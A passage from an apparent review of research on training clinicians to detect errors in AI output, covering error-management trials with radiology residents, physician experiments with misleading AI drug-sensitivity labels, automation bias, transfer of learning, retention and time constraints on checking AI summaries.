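The groups did equally well on familiar cases. On novel cases, residents who had answered difficult questions scored 15 points higher than those who had answered easy ones and 20 points higher than the control group. If practice on AI errors worked the same way, a test made up of cases like those in the course could miss the main benefit of the practice.

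More residents dropped out of the difficult group than the control group, and those who stayed may have been more motivated. The dropouts are unlikely to explain the whole result. For the difficult group's average to fall to the control group's 40.9%, the 25 residents who left would have had to score about 5% on average, assuming the control group's dropouts would have scored the same as those who stayed in that group. Nobody supervised the test, so some residents may also have shared answers.

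Aliaga and colleagues attribute 87.2% of the difference between the difficult and easy groups to the number of mistakes residents made. That figure is less certain than the difference itself, because the researchers randomised the questions but not the mistakes. Difficult questions also made residents look closely at the type and position of the bleeding. If the test asked for the same kind of detail, the difficult group had more practice at it. In that group, first-year residents unexpectedly did better on novel cases than senior residents. The first-years had also made more mistakes in training, so the questions may have been too easy to teach the seniors much.

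The biggest difference between this trial and adversarial cases is that these residents made their own mistakes, while in an adversarial case the AI makes the mistake and the learner tries to find it. Aliaga and colleagues cite work by Wong (2023) in which deliberately making errors helped people apply their learning to very different problems more than spotting and correcting other people's errors did. An exercise in which learners only mark the faults in an AI note could therefore lose some of the benefit.

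A learner who approves the faulty warfarin prescription, however, has made a mistake of their own. If the trial's explanation is right, learners gain most when they commit to a decision, get it wrong and find out why. Cases would then need to be hard enough that learners miss a good share of the errors. Asking for the learner's own prescription before showing the AI's would also help, since they might make the same mistake unaided.

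Specific feedback also seems to matter. Aliaga and colleagues discuss a study of veterinary students learning to analyse blood smears, in which error management training had no advantage. All the students received instruction before practising and were told only whether their answers were right or wrong. An online module that only marks "accept" as wrong before moving on to the next case might have as little effect.

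### When the outcomes contradict the AI

An experiment with practising doctors suggests that using an AI tool is not enough to teach clinicians its weaknesses. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) recruited physicians through an online research platform and asked them to treat 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. Physicians decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100.

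The labels had no bearing on whether the drug worked. It worked equally well in both groups in one experiment, with 105 physicians, and had no effect in either group in the other, with 118.

| | Drug works (105 physicians) | Drug does nothing (118 physicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who recovered with the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Patients who recovered without it | 20% | 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
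| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Effectiveness rating, "highly sensitive" | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Effectiveness rating, "less sensitive" | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both groups | 50 | 0 |

In both experiments, physicians gave the drug more often to patients whom the AI had labelled highly sensitive, and believed it worked better for those patients. In the second experiment, they also believed that a useless drug worked. After watching all 60 outcomes, the physicians in the first experiment still rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5. Their general attitudes to AI did not significantly affect how they treated patients.

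The physicians' own decisions partly hid the AI's error. In the first experiment, they treated so many of the "highly sensitive" patients that, on average, only about three of the 30 went without the drug, too few to show how such patients do untreated. Treating this group more often also improved its results. At the average treatment rates, about 65% of the "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with 48% of the others, so a physician who compared only these two rates would have concluded that the AI was right. Clinical AI could cause the same problem if doctors treat the patients a tool singles out, because the results can then seem to confirm a wrong label.

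That explanation doesn't account for the second experiment, in which physicians treated about 11 of the 30 "less sensitive" patients and left about 19 untreated. Roughly 70% of each group recovered. Although the physicians had the comparison they needed, they still rated the drug at 47.

Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that deferring to the AI may have been reasonable, because the physicians knew nothing about the disease and nobody had told them whether the system had been tested. They argue that the outcomes should at least have changed the physicians' ratings of the drug. This argument is persuasive for the useless drug. But the experiments had no group that worked without labels, and internet users in an earlier study made the same mistakes with labels that the researchers had not explicitly attributed to AI. The results may therefore reflect how people learn from labels more than they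 reflect trust in AI.

The two experiments gave different kinds of feedback, which matters for training. The physicians found out what happened to each patient, but nobody told them that a label was wrong, so they had to infer it from a pattern across 60 cases. In the spacecraft experiment, the experimenter told the operators how many faults they had missed. This difference supports a debriefing in which the teacher names the AI's error and shows the evidence. It doesn't prove that such a debriefing works, because the experiments differed in many other ways and neither compared training with and without explicit feedback.

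In a study of 272 people, *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Wang, 2026) found that information about an AI's overall accuracy did not improve participants' decisions, but information about its performance on similar past cases did, especially when the AI was confident and wrong. Participants did not report understanding the system any better, and Wang suggests that people learn how far to rely on an AI "through exposure rather than explanation". However, these participants saw a record of how well the AI had done, which the physicians treating the invented disease never had. The information may also have worked as an aid at the moment of decision, like the traffic light described earlier, so its effect could disappear once the information is removed.

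Exposure without correction may even teach the error. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* reports an experiment in which people learned to classify tissue samples by their proportions of dark and light cells, then classified 60 samples with advice from a fictitious AI. The advice was right for 50 samples and wrong for all ten that had one particular mix of cells. People took on the AI's bias. A training case carries the same risk if a learner accepts the wrong output and leaves before anyone explains the error. Showing the correct output beside the faulty one during the debriefing should reduce this risk.

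### Suspicion without skill

Practice on faulty output could make clinicians reject more AI output, whether right or wrong, much as practice on mostly abnormal X-rays led students to report abnormalities that weren't there. The effect might be stronger in an AI course. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that an aid's failures change people's trust and behaviour more than its successes do. Even a set with equal numbers of right and wrong outputs might therefore leave learners too distrustful.

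None of the studies that favour training on errors rules out the possibility that it makes people more suspicious in general. In the spacecraft experiment, students who had encountered faults that the aid missed requested about 19 pieces of information a minute while the aid was silent, compared with about 14 for the others. The extra checking helped them, and in the simulation it took only a few mouse clicks. The researchers did not report how often students refused a correct diagnosis. The CT trial had no machine advice to refuse. Airport hit rates count only the planted threats that officers find, so an officer who stopped every bag would score 100%.

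Control cases are the main protection, provided the teacher discusses them as fully as the adversarial ones. The airport messages about needless alarms serve the same purpose. Ending a course with sets in which errors are less common, as suggested earlier, should also help, because learners won't return to work having just seen a string of failures.

### Errors that nobody practised

The spacecraft experiments suggest that people learn to distrust the function they have seen fail. Another process-control experiment had a similar result. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours and were tested a week later. Those who had trained with an aid that missed faults were very prone to follow it when it misdiagnosed one.

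Bahner and colleagues call this narrow learning desirable, because a person should trust a tool's reliable functions and doubt its unreliable ones. A radiologist who knows that a program often marks harmless bends in arteries but seldom misses an aneurysm is right to question the marks it makes more than the scans it leaves unmarked. Narrow learning becomes a problem when a function that never failed in training fails at work.

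Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should cover every function of an aid and how each can fail. For an AI summary, those failures include omissions, invented facts and statements copied from a faulty record. A course on hallucinations alone might leave learners as likely as before to miss the apixaban error.

The CT trial is more encouraging about transfer, since its benefit appeared only on novel cases. But those cases still involved bleeding or raised pressure in the skull, which the residents had just studied. A comparable result for AI errors would be a learner who practised on missing anticoagulants and then noticed a missing insulin dose. Catching a false finding in a scan report would require much broader transfer, because it takes a different check and different medical knowledge.

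A course designer can check for transfer by leaving one failure mode out of the practice set and using it only in the test. For example, learners might practise on omissions and invented citations, then face a summary that repeats a wrong methotrexate schedule from the record. Varying the patients, wording and layout within each failure mode also helps, because otherwise learners may come to recognise how the cases are made, as the airport officers might be doing.

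### Forgetting, and the time to check

Most of this evidence covers a single day. The CT residents took their test in the hour after the teaching, and the spacecraft students took theirs in the same session as their training. In the experiment with a week's gap, people trained on different kinds of failure began the three-hour test with different levels of trust in the aid, but those differences disappeared during the test. People may adjust to the tool they are using, and if it works well for months, the effect of a course could wear off.

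In the spacecraft study, a single failure during the test brought the untrained students almost level with the trained ones, so a short reminder might restore a faded habit. Occasional planted cases at work, or a regular set like those in PERFORMS, could serve as reminders. Nobody knows how often clinicians would need one. The cleft study tested its trainees in four cycles, using 200 cases that stayed the same and 100 that changed. A retention study should also include cases that change, because people who see the same case again may remember the answer.

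Even if the skill lasts, clinicians need time to apply it. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, complacency appears when people have several tasks competing for their attention. The spacecraft students had two small extra jobs, writing down a reading every minute and clicking on a symbol when it appeared, and those with failure experience still checked more. But a ward is much busier. If checking an AI summary properly took four minutes and a doctor had 30 to sign in a day, the checks would take two hours.

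Training can help a little by teaching doctors which checks to make first. A doctor who looks only for anticoagulants, insulin and allergies in the record might need one minute instead of four, though they would miss other errors. Once learners know the method, practice sessions should include a time limit and interruptions. Evaluators should then find out whether clinicians still open the record when they return to work. If they don't have time, the hospital has to change the workload or the software, for instance by linking each line of a summary to its source. Such links would make invented facts quicker to check, but they wouldn't help clinicians notice an omitted drug, because the summary would have no line about it.

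More time would not prevent all of these errors either. About 80% of the students who acted on the false diagnosis in the spacecraft experiment had skipped at least some of the relevant readings. The other 20% followed the aid even though they had looked at every reading they needed to prove it wrong. A debriefing therefore has to help the first group practise looking for evidence and the second work through what the evidence meant.
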